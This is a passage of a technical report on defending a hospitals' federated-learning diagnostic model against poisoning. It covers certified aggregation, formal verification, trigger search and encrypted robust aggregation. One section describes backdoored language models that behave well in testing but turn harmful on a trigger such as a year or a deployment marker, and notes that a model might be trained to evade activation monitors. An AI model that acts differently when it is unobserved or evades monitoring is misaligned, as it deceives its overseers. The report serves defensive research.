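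In theory, more rounds of honest training after the attack increase the radius. But in these tests the clipping limit was at least 200 times the noise level, so every factor in the product was practically 1 and the extra rounds barely changed the radius. If the limit were only twice the noise level, 40 clean rounds would multiply the radius by about 2.5. But for the hospitals' model, which has a million parameters, the noise would then be 500 times as long as the clipped model.

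The experiments used logistic regression, a linear classifier, on loan records, handwritten digits, and a larger set of digits and letters. The largest model had about 37,000 parameters. More noise allowed the method to certify larger triggers but lowered accuracy. Replacing the average with a geometric median, which gave the attacker less weight, increased the radius considerably.

Several assumptions make this certificate a poor fit for the hospitals:

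- The proof requires a convex loss, which logistic regression has but neural networks generally do not.
- Each attacker strikes only once. *CRFL* suggests analysing repeated attacks one period at a time, but the hospitals' attackers could poison all 50 rounds.
- The calculation depends on choices that the attacker makes in secret. A radius calculated for an update multiplied by ten does not apply if the attacker multiplies it by 100.
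- The value of $L$ in the experiments assumes that labels stay the same, although the simulated attackers changed them. The radius therefore doesn't account for an intruder who marks scans and also relabels them.

### A later test and newer certificates

Fang and Chen also tested this method in 2023, using their sign-flipping attack on neural networks. At a low noise level, the attack succeeded almost every time. They raised the noise until the calculated radius exceeded the size of the trigger in every round. This stopped the attack in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy compared with plain averaging. Because these networks do not meet the theorem's convexity assumption, the experiment tests clipping and noise as a practical defence, not the theorem.

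Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, try to improve the bound by reducing the attackers' weight. They give less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, combine the updates with a weighted geometric median, then clip the result and add noise. They claim a larger certified radius, which is plausible because the attacker's weight appears in the denominator of the formula. But this weighting would not target a single compromised hospital, since no other attacker would be sending similar updates, and two compromised hospitals could avoid it by making their updates look different.

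*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) gives a more flexible certificate for ordinary, non-federated training. It sets separate limits on the number of altered training records, the change to each record's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. Rose and Oprea train on random subsets of the data and add noise to the training features, the training labels and the test input. The framework calculates a bound for each component and combines the bounds, so changing the noise or an attack limit does not require a new proof by hand.

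This approach accounts for changed labels, but it assumes an attacker can alter only data. Its bound doesn't cover a hospital that sends a made-up update unless the consortium also verifies local training. Two compromised hospitals could falsify 2,000 of the 20,000 records. A random subset of just ten would then contain at least one false record about 65% of the time, so the consortium would depend heavily on the added noise to hide the changes.

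### Voting among separate models

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a much simpler proof by counting votes. It divides the clients into groups, trains one model per group with any federated learning method, and has the models vote on each input. A malicious client can completely corrupt its own group's model but cannot affect the others.

If the 20 hospitals form ten pairs, two malicious hospitals can alter at most two votes. An 8–2 result can fall to 6–4, which leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but a 7–3 result can become a 5–5 tie. Each vote switched from the leader to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so the lead must be more than twice the number of votes the attackers control to guarantee that the diagnosis stays the same.

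The table shows the closest two-way vote that would survive for different group sizes.

| Separate models | Records per model | One malicious hospital | Two malicious hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 12–8 | 13–7 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 7–3 | 8–2 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 4–1 | 5–0 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 4–0 | none |

The main drawback is that each of the ten models learns from only two hospitals, which loses much of the benefit of training across all of them. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, at most one model will have learned to recognise it, and the other nine may outvote it. The certificate would then guarantee only that a limited number of poisoned hospitals can't change a wrong diagnosis. Training takes about the same total computation as before, because each hospital still helps to train only one model, but every diagnosis requires running all ten.

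Pairing hospitals also undermines secure aggregation, because each hospital can work out its partner's update from the pair's average. With pairs, the hospitals could not keep their minimum group size of 18.

Overlapping groups let each model learn from more hospitals. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains each model on a random selection of clients, so one client may contribute to many models. If two of 20 hospitals are malicious, 44.7% of the 15,504 possible groups of five include at least one of them. The result of a vote among all these models would survive the attack if the leading prediction had about 95% of the votes. With only four models, each trained on a separate group of five, no result could be certified against two attackers.

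Training 15,504 diagnostic models would be impractical, so the hospitals would have to train a random sample and allow for sampling error. If they trained 500, each hospital would help train about 125. Fang and Chen left this defence out of their tests because it requires hundreds of models.

The voting argument works for any trigger, any type of classifier and any number of attack rounds. But it requires the groups to be separate, so a shared source of labels or scans would undermine it. Because the contractor runs the training for every group, the certificate also depends on the contractor behaving honestly or the hospitals verifying its work.

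### A bound from differential privacy

Client-level differential privacy limits how much one client can change the distribution of trained models, whether that client is a victim or an attacker. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this limit to certify predictions.

Suppose delta is zero, which is called pure differential privacy. Then $k$ malicious hospitals can reduce the leading diagnosis's probability $p_A$ by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and can increase the runner-up's probability $p_B$ by at most the same factor. The leader is certain to stay ahead if

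$$p_A > e^{2k\varepsilon}\,p_B .$$

| Epsilon | Required ratio, one attacker | Required ratio, two attackers | Leader's minimum probability with two diagnoses and two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 403 | about 163,000 | 99.9994% |

An epsilon of 3 may be acceptable for privacy but is almost useless for this certificate. A positive delta makes the condition slightly stricter. A reviewer should also check how the vendor defined neighbouring datasets. An attacker replaces a hospital's contribution, which counts as two changes if epsilon covers only adding or removing a hospital. For two attackers and an epsilon of 0.5, the required ratio would then rise from 7.4 to 55.

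The probabilities in this condition are averages over the randomness of training, including the noise. The hospitals would therefore have to repeat the whole training many times and average the models' confidence in each diagnosis, rather than rely on one model. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each certified-accuracy experiment. With 1,000 models, each estimated probability has a margin of error of 0.048 at 99% confidence. For two diagnoses, two attackers and an epsilon of 0.5, the average for the leading diagnosis would then need to be about 93% instead of 88%.

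Even if all 1,000 models were completely certain, the certified ratio would be only about 20, too low for two attackers once epsilon exceeds about 0.75. At an epsilon of 3, even a more efficient statistical limit would require about 750,000 training runs, all producing the same result.

Each run also uses the patients' data again, so the privacy losses add up to a total epsilon of 500 over 1,000 runs at 0.5 each. Xie and colleagues kept the total to about 10 by using only 70 models at an epsilon of 0.145 each, and they certified some predictions against up to about four malicious clients at 80% confidence. But at that privacy level, accuracy in telling aeroplanes from birds was only 64%, where guessing would score about 50%.

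Results were better on an easier task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, with 200 clients. At an epsilon of 0.63, the models averaged 97% accuracy, and the method certified some predictions against about four malicious clients before allowing for sampling error. Lowering epsilon to 0.28 reduced accuracy to 73%, which reduced the number of malicious clients the method could certify against. Delta was 0.0029, which is high for 200 clients.

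For the 20 hospitals, client-level noise was already too large at an epsilon of 3. At an epsilon of 0.5, with the same 50 rounds and delta of one in a million, the noise would be about 2,850 times as long as the longest possible average update, and it would have to be twice that to cover replacement.

Record-level privacy needs less noise, but its bound depends on the number of poisoned records instead of the number of poisoned hospitals. If an intruder falsifies 50 scans and epsilon is 0.5, the required ratio is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In a test with ten clients, Xie and colleagues could certify predictions against at most about 12 poisoned records. Their record-level guarantee also assumes that malicious clients run the agreed private training program, so the hospitals would need to verify that they do.

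The same mathematics can limit the attack success rate. With pure differential privacy, $k$ attackers can multiply a trigger's average success rate by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is 2.7 for two attackers and an epsilon of 0.5. If clean models call 4% of marked scans healthy, poisoned models would do so at most 11% of the time on average across training runs, though a single run could still produce a worse model. At an epsilon of 3, the multiplier for two attackers is 403, so the limit exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

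Rose and Oprea cite newer work by Saxena and colleagues (2026) that calculates certificates from a privacy profile, which gives the smallest delta for every epsilon. Using the profile makes it easier to analyse methods with many noisy steps, such as DP-SGD, but the certificates still require a strong privacy guarantee.

### Which certificate the hospitals could use

| | Clipping and noise (*CRFL*) | Separate models and a vote | Client-level differential privacy |
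|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Same prediction if the trigger is below a calculated size | Same majority vote despite a stated number of malicious clients | Same average prediction despite a stated number of malicious clients |
| Main assumptions | Convex loss, one attack round, known attack strength, honest server | Separate groups, honest server | Low client-level epsilon, server that clips and adds noise correctly |
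| Main cost | Accuracy lost to noise, and 1,000 noisy copies of one model | Fewer records per model, or hundreds of overlapping models | Accuracy lost to noise, and many training runs that each use up privacy |
| Models covered | Logistic regression with up to about 37,000 parameters in the original tests | Any classifier, because the proof only counts votes | Any classifier in theory; tests used small image networks and a two-layer text network |

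Only the vote could realistically give a proven bound on what two hospitals can change by attacking a neural network with a million parameters through all 50 rounds. The participating hospitals could keep a shared model trained on everyone's data and use the vote to check it. They would accept the shared model's diagnosis only if at least eight of the ten smaller models agreed, and refer all other scans to a doctor.

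With at most two malicious hospitals, an 8–2 vote means that at least six of the ten models would have given the same diagnosis after clean training. Poisoning could therefore cause extra referrals, but it could not make the system accept a diagnosis that most clean models would reject. The hospitals would have to train both sets of models and find another way to protect updates within each pair. A trial without an attacker would show how many scans reach 8–2 and how often those diagnoses are correct.

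## Verifying and inspecting the finished model

The vote described above requires the consortium to train ten extra models. A regulator, or a hospital that joins later, may have had no say in the training and receive only the finished shared model. Either can still use formal verification to prove that the model has a stated property, or look for signs of a backdoor.

### Bounds and cases

A verifier needs a specification, which Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* as preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. For one diseased patient's scan, the precondition might be that no pixel value changes by more than 0.1, and the postcondition that the model still diagnoses disease. The verifier proves the property by ruling out every counterexample.

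The verifier can do this with bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. Suppose a scan has only two pixels, $x$ and $y$, both equal to 0.5, and each may vary between 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 has a minimum of $2 \times 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.2$ and a maximum of $2 \times 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.8$. Its value is always positive, so ReLU never changes it and the verifier can treat the neuron as a plain weighted sum.

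A second neuron with weights 1 and −1 ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so it may or may not be active. After ReLU, its value is between 0 and 0.2. Suppose the network's output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's, and a positive output means disease. The ranges alone give a minimum output of $0.2 - 2 \times 0.2 = -0.2$, so they do not rule out a changed diagnosis. But no scan produces that output. The first neuron is lowest when $x$ is 0.4 and $y$ is 0.6, while the second is highest when $x$ is 0.6 and $y$ is 0.4.

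The verifier can settle the question by splitting it into cases:

- If $x \le y$, the second neuron outputs zero. The network's output equals the first neuron's value, which is at least 0.2.
- If $x > y$, the output is $(2x - y) - 2(x - y) = y$, which is at least 0.4.

The output is positive in both cases, which proves the property. However, each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion. Modern verifiers therefore tighten the bounds before they split. In this example, the second neuron's output never exceeds the line $(x - y)/2 + 0.1$. Substituting this line for the neuron's output shows, without splitting, that the network's output is at least $x - 0.2$, which is at least 0.2.

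Dolcetti and colleagues distinguish complete methods, which give a definite answer if run for long enough, from incomplete ones, which approximate the network and may fail to prove a true property. Incomplete methods can handle larger networks.

### The scale of current verifiers

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on this July's competition. Each question consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

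The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a question is. For example, in some questions about the largest network, only a single pixel could change. A better comparison for the hospitals is a pair of image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. With a limit of 100 seconds per question, the winner answered 160 of 200 questions about these, 127 of them with a proof. Each image had 3,072 input values, whereas a greyscale scan of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144.

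Vision transformers are harder to verify. One set of questions in the competition covered two small models, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this often lowers its accuracy. The competition included classifiers trained this way on small photographs. Those designed for changes of up to 2/255 were 84% to 85% accurate, while those designed for changes of up to 8/255 were 57% to 58% accurate.

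Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The hospitals should therefore use two independent verifiers and check that the proof applies to the software that will run the model. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that a separate program can check.

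### Proving that a trigger does not exist

The usual specification covers small changes to one scan, but a backdoor needs a different specification because a single trigger changes the model's answer on many scans. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) shows how to prove that a network has no such trigger, provided the user specifies the trigger's shape, the attacker's chosen output and a minimum attack success rate.

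They tested the method on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger that could be in any of 676 positions. For each position, the verifier lets the nine covered pixels take any value and keeps the rest fixed. It then uses bound propagation to find conditions that the nine values must meet to produce the attacker's output. It repeats this for several images, then uses a solver to check whether any nine values meet all the conditions together. If no such values exist for any position, no trigger of that shape works on all of those images.

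Pham and Sun tried this on 51 networks, with ten possible outputs for each, using up to 100 images. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no trigger worked on all the images. But this doesn't rule out a trigger that works on 99 images out of 100.

Combining proofs with sampling can rule out triggers that work most of the time. A trigger with a 90% success rate would work on all of five randomly chosen images with a probability of at least $0.9^5$, or 59%, so at most 41% of such groups could have no trigger that works on all five images. For one small network and one output, the verifier found no such trigger in 95 groups in a row, which was enough to reject a 90% success rate with a 1% risk of error. Because this conclusion relies on sampling, it applies only to the kind of images in the sample.

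Pham and Sun tested this second method on six networks with at most 50 neurons per layer. With groups of five and a success rate of 90%, it cleared three networks for all ten outputs. Some of the other checks timed out after ten hours.

### Why the trigger's form matters

The analyst has to decide how large a change to an image still counts as a trigger. If a trigger could cover the whole image, every working model would have one. An attacker could paste a healthy patient's scan over a diseased patient's scan, and even a model with no backdoor would classify the image as healthy.

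The hospitals could allow a large square in case the real trigger is bigger than they expect. The proof would also cover any pattern that fits inside the square, but a larger square makes an inconclusive result more likely. Pham and Sun's method does not cover triggers that vary freely from image to image, and a trigger such as "looks like a scan from this scanner" would be hard to express as a stamp of fixed size.

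Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that checking for a backdoor is harder in the worst case than checking robustness when the trigger's pixels have a finite set of possible values. A robustness check determines whether any permitted change to one scan alters the diagnosis, while a backdoor check determines whether one trigger works on every scan. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no general method can check for such a backdoor with a manageable number of robustness checks. Pham and Sun avoid part of this difficulty by checking a sample of images instead of every possible one.

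### Searching without a proof

Testing tools can be very effective at finding counterexamples when they exist, but cannot show that none exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, used gradients to find 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182. Its simple bounds produced only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

A failed search is much less informative than a successful one. SobolBox samples inputs and then searches near the most extreme outputs, so it may be wrong when it reports no violation. The competition also includes networks with hidden counterexamples that gradient searches tend to miss, and an attacker would want a backdoor trigger to be similarly hard to find.

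Searching for a backdoor usually means trying to reconstruct its trigger. Neural Cleanse, an influential method from 2019, looks for the smallest patch that makes a model give a chosen output $t$ on a set of clean images $x_i$:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_i \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m \odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. The method repeats the search for every output and flags any that needs an unusually small patch.

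Suppose the patches for five diagnoses have sizes 6, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The median is 45, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard statistical adjustment, to get 7.4. The smallest patch is 39 below the median, which gives a score of $39/7.4$, or 5.3. The method treats anything above 2 as suspicious, so it would flag this diagnosis.

If the hospitals' model chooses only between "healthy" and "diseased", this test can never flag a backdoor. Two patch sizes are always equally far from their median, so both diagnoses score 0.67 even if one patch is tiny. The hospitals would have to compare the patch sizes with those from models they know to be clean. They would also need another method for backdoors triggered by a feature spread across the whole scan, because these have no small patch.

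### Activations, weights and trained detectors

An inspector can also use activation analysis, which involves recording the neurons' values as the network processes inputs and looking for unusual patterns. One version from 2018 groups the training records by their activations, assuming that poisoned records form their own cluster. Each hospital could run this on its own records, but an intruder at a hospital could falsify its report.

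Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. A trained detector learns from examples to classify whole models as clean or poisoned. The hospitals already have suitable examples if they trained trial models for their backdoor test. But the tester chose the triggers in those models, so the detector might recognise only similar triggers.

The largest evaluation of these methods was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the inspector had reference models for comparison, but it became much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger reconstruction needed more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach.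 Methods developed for images often failed on language, and adapting them took the teams considerable work.

TrojAI also found that models can acquire weaknesses resembling backdoors without an attacker. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. Pham and Sun's search similarly found two triggers that worked at least 80% of the time on one of their clean networks. If most of the diseased patients' scans come from one hospital that prints a label in the corner, the hospitals' model might learn to associate the label with disease. A backdoor scanner that flagged the label would have found a real fault, but not evidence of an attack.

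### Scanning language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis, because the possible inputs are too numerous and some triggers too subtle for traditional detection to be feasible. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves well in testing but becomes harmful when its instructions mention a certain year. Ordinary safety tests would miss this unless they included that year.

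Newer scanners have had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the results of Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, which requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal and was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Models tested | Flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 41 with a backdoor that produces a fixed output | 36 | 12% false negatives |
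| 13 clean models | 0 | 0% false positives |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. The formula used for triggered scans gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 21%. If one in ten of the models an inspector receives has a backdoor of this type, a model that passes still has about a 1.3% chance of having one at the measured error rates. At the same prevalence but with a 21% false positive rate, only about a third of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

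The 12% false negative rate applies only to backdoors with a fixed output. In a harder test, where the harmful output varied, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code.

A scanner may find a useful clue without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt starts with a special deployment marker. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a human investigator would know from them where to look. A scanner that reported only working triggers would have discarded them.

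Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's activations to detect when it was about to misbehave. Given one input with the backdoor trigger and one without, the classifiers scored the triggered input as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. However, researchers had deliberately backdoored these models, and an attacker who knew about the monitor might train the model to evade it.

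### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker who trains a model for someone else can plant a backdoor that is undetectable in practice, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In one backdoor construction, the attacker adds a component that changes the model's output when the input contains a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can create such an input, so a tester who can only query the model has practically no chance of finding one. But an inspector who can read the parameters might notice the component.

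A stronger construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the parameters and the training data. It works for certain models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern but looks like the usual one. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

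This proof means that no vendor can truthfully promise an efficient scanner that finds every backdoor in every kind of model. However, as Wurm points out, the proof concerns a particular construction, so it does not apply to every backdoor. It also does not directly cover the hospitals' network if training changes all its layers. The hospitals can make this kind of attack harder by generating the starting parameters from random numbers that all 20 contribute, so that the contractor cannot choose them.

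### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows this for problems whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure.

Suppose the correct answer for an input $(a, b)$ is $2a - b$, so the answer for (3, 1) is 5, but a backdoor makes the model return 0. The user picks a random shift, say (10, 4), and queries the model on the shifted input (13, 5) and on the shift itself. The model returns 21 and 16, and the difference is the correct answer, 5. The attacker cannot predict the shift, so the two queries are unlikely to set off the backdoor, and the user does not need to know whether one exists.

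The defence relies on the structure of the correct answers, so it does not require trust in the model. Medical diagnosis has no such simple structure. For example, adding one patient's scan to another does not produce a scan whose diagnosis is the sum of the two.

For ordinary networks, backdoor removal has to be tested by experiment. One option is fine-tuning on clean data, which the hospitals might already use during training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not dependably remove backdoors from language models, but that targeted latent adversarial training removed them more effectively in tests. This technique disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist. It does not require knowledge of the trigger.

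Reese and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, because some of the backdoor may survive. Any removal step also changes the model, so the hospitals would have to repeat their accuracy tests and formal verification.

### Inspecting a model without the data

Most of these methods need more than the model itself. In federated learning, the inspector may have no representative data, because the records never leave the hospitals.

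| Method | What the inspector needs | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a trigger is absent | Representative scans and a stated trigger form | Each hospital's own scans |
| Trigger reconstruction | Clean scans | Each hospital's own scans, or public ones |
| Activation clustering | Training records | Each hospital, for its own records only |
| Weight analysis or a trained detector | Reference models with the same architecture | The consortium's trial models |

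Public scans are the easiest substitute, but they may not include the kind of patient the backdoor affects. If a trigger works only on children's scans, a search that uses adults' scans could miss it. Hou (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Intelligence*, proposes a detector called DeDe that needs neither the training data nor knowledge of the trigger type. DeDe is designed for models trained on unlabelled data by self-supervised learning, so the hospitals would first have to show that it works on their diagnostic classifier.

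Alternatively, each hospital could run the same trigger search on its own scans and share only the results. If each search had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 hospitals would be 64%. Each hospital could therefore send any suspected trigger to the others, which would test it on their own patients' scans. A trigger that works at many hospitals deserves investigation. One that works at a single hospital may reflect a quirk of its scans, but it could also be a backdoor aimed at that hospital's patients, so the others should not dismiss it just because it fails on their scans.

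Two compromised hospitals could hide what they found or raise a false alarm, but they could not stop the other 18 from searching. A reconstructed trigger might contain traces of the scans used to find it, so the hospitals would need to include the sharing of triggers in their privacy analysis.

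## Combining privacy, verification and backdoor resistance in one system

Inspecting the finished model is the last chance to catch a backdoor, but the hospitals would rather keep poisoned updates out during training. They also want to hide the updates from the contractor and check its calculations. Measures that serve one of these aims often interfere with the others.

### Why the measures conflict

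Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, which a filter needs to compare. Suppose five hospitals send 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 2.00 for one parameter. The contractor sees only the sum, 2.19. Five updates of 0.438 would give the same sum but a median of 0.438 instead of 0.05, so the contractor cannot calculate the median from the sum alone. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) states that almost all privacy techniques support only linear operations, such as addition, while robust aggregation rules are often non-linear.

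Cryptography can compute a median on hidden values, or prove that someone computed it correctly, but sorting the values takes a lot of computation in both cases. An ordinary sorting program takes different steps depending on which of two values is larger, so anyone who could observe the steps would learn about the values. As Lesaignoux and colleagues explain, a protected program must do the same work whatever the data. Even a single comparison has to process every bit, while an ordinary program could stop at the first bit that differs. Comparing every pair among 20 hospitals takes 190 comparisons per parameter, or 190 million per round for the hospitals' model. Better sorting methods would still need tens of millions. Clustering is even harder, because the number of steps it needs depends on the data.

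Noise added for privacy can also make honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart. If the hospitals do not trust the contractor to add noise, each must add its own. With the record-level settings used earlier (a noise multiplier of 10.9, 1,000 records per hospital and one training step per round), the noise in each update is about 11 times as long as the longest possible true update. Even if two honest hospitals had identical true updates, the cosine between their noisy updates would be only about 0.008, so a filter that required a cosine of 0.9 would reject every hospital. A malicious hospital could also leave out the noise and send a deliberate change of the same length, which would look like an honest hospital's noise in both length and direction.

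### Proving that a hidden update is within a limit

RoFL, EIFFeL (2022) and RiseFL (2024) keep updates hidden and have each client prove that its update stays within a limit, typically on the update's length. Suppose the squared length may be at most 9 and a hospital's update is (1, 1). The hospital commits to both numbers and to the margin, $9 - (1^2 + 1^2) = 7$. It then proves in zero knowledge that the margin is not negative, for example by writing it in binary as 111 and proving that each digit is 0 or 1. The update (3, 1) would leave a margin of −1, which three binary digits cannot represent.

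The hospital must also show that it masked the same update it committed to. Otherwise, it could prove that a harmless update is short and send a different one. The homomorphic check on the total, described earlier, would reveal a mismatch but not identify the hospital responsible. An intruder could therefore stop training by causing mismatches.

Proofs like these let the hospitals enforce clipping without showing their updates to the contractor. But the FLPoison benchmark showed that clipping alone is a weak defence against backdoors. *PRoVeFL* adds that EIFFeL and two similar systems, ELSA and ACORN, treat the previous round's global update as a trusted reference instead of analysing how the current updates are distributed. If a backdoor had already influenced round 16, the reference for round 17 would be contaminated.

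### Filtering updates that nobody can read

BREA (2020) and ByzSecAgg (2025) use secure multiparty computation to select updates the way Multi-Krum does. This relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking shares. With arithmetic modulo 100, one hospital could split 5 into 62 and 43, and another could split 9 into 30 and 79. One party receives the first share of each number, and the other receives the second.

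To find the difference between the numbers, each party subtracts its own shares. They get 32 and 64, which add up to 96, or −4 modulo 100. Neither party needs to know the 5 or the 9. But Krum needs squared differences, and the parties cannot square a shared number without extra steps, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. For 20 hospitals and a million parameters, comparing every pair takes 190 million squares per round. If the protocol reveals the distances to the contractor, the contractor can also see which hospitals have similar updates, and so perhaps similar patients.

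Some systems reduce the overhead by disguising values before decrypting them. Suppose three updates have Krum scores of 4, 7 and 30, and the parties multiply each by a secret number, 13. A server that sees 52, 91 and 390 can pick the lowest score without knowing its true value. But anyone who sees these products and learns that the first score was 4 can divide 52 by 4 to get the secret number, then use it to recover the other two scores.

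*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found a weakness in ShieldFL, a 2022 system that filters encrypted updates by cosine similarity. ShieldFL's masked values are strongly correlated, so one leaked value exposes the others. The paper proposes a fix that uses two servers and handles linear and non-linear operations separately, which removes the need for shared noise.

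*PRoVeFL* also multiplies encrypted updates by a secret number that the parties generate together. Its servers jointly decrypt the masked results, then sort and filter them, so the system works with Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. The paper reports that it runs up to ten times as fast as ELSA and up to 100 times as fast as Prio, another multi-server system. The hospitals should ask how it stops a curious server from recovering the secret number with the help of a compromised hospital, which knows its own update.

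*PRoVeFL* compares its system with 16 others and lists only three of them as combining privacy, robustness and verifiable aggregation. None of the three relies on a single server, since two use at least two servers and the other works peer to peer. Even the count of three may be too high, because according to the paper's text, one of them, MUDGUARD, does not let clients verify that the servers enforced the robust rule.

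### Encrypted averages of small groups

PROFILE, from *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, groups clients into buckets and looks for anomalies in each bucket's encrypted total rather than in individual updates. Suppose honest hospitals would send 0.05 for a parameter and one attacker sends 0.60. In a bucket of five, the attacker raises the average to 0.16, which stands out from the 0.05 of all-honest buckets. In a bucket of ten, the average rises only to 0.105. Larger buckets hide individual hospitals better but also make attacks harder to detect. The thesis calls this trade-off the leakage–detectability frontier.

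The detection rate was between 0.87 and 0.99 across all datasets and non-adaptive attacks, and accuracy was within two to three percentage points of FLTrust's on unencrypted updates. But the thesis excludes adaptive attackers who suppress the statistical signals in each round. In the example, an attacker could send 0.16 instead of 0.60, which would raise the average of a bucket of five to only 0.072. The hospitals' attackers take part in all 50 rounds, so they have time to take small steps.

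A bucket of five would also be smaller than the hospitals' minimum group size of 18. If two of the five hospitals were compromised, each honest update would be hidden by only two other honest ones. The hospitals would also need to know who can decrypt the data, since that party might be able to read individual updates.

### Hiding the model from the server as well

In ordinary secure aggregation, the contractor still learns the sum of the clients' updates, which may reveal something about a rare disease or a small group. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) hides the sum too. The server adds up the masked updates and returns the still-masked total to the clients. The clients then use the server to exchange encrypted information that lets them, but not the server, remove the masks.

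Clients can also check the total. Each client hashes the masked total and uses the hash to generate one random number per parameter. It multiplies each value in its update by the corresponding random number, adds up the products and sends the sum in masked form. As with Zhou's tags, the clients' sums should add up to the result of the same calculation on the correct total.

In Zhou's scheme, a server that knew the secret key could return a false total with the right tag, such as (14, 6) instead of (7, 9). In EIFL, changing the total changes the hash, which changes the list. If the list for the false total were (5, 2), the clients' answers would add up to 53, while the false total would give 82, so the two would not match. The list can therefore be public, and a compromised hospital gains nothing by leaking it.

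With 20 clients and 100,000 parameters, each client needed about 2.1 seconds of computation per round, including about 0.13 seconds to check the total. Accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with plain averaging, mainly because EIFL rounds the numbers to 16 bits.

EIFL offers no resistance to poisoning. Liao and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol, and they do not consider clients who upload false information to help a malicious server. A compromised hospital could also send the finished model to the contractor. Because the contractor can no longer read the combined model, one of the hospitals would have to do any fine-tuning on clean data.

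### Proving that a filter ran correctly

In September 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a different compromise, in which the server sees every update but must prove to everyone else that it filtered and averaged the updates by the agreed rule. They designed the filter around operations that take little computation to prove.

Each client rescales its update to a length of 1. It publishes a commitment to every rescaled parameter and another to the original length, and gives the server the numbers needed to open them. The server adds the rescaled updates to get a reference direction and computes the cosine between each update and this sum. For 20 hospitals, this takes 20 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. The example below uses a cosine threshold of 0.7.

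| Hospital | Rescaled update | Cosine with the sum | Hidden bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.97 | 1 |
| C | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.81 | 1 |
| D | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.58 | 0 |

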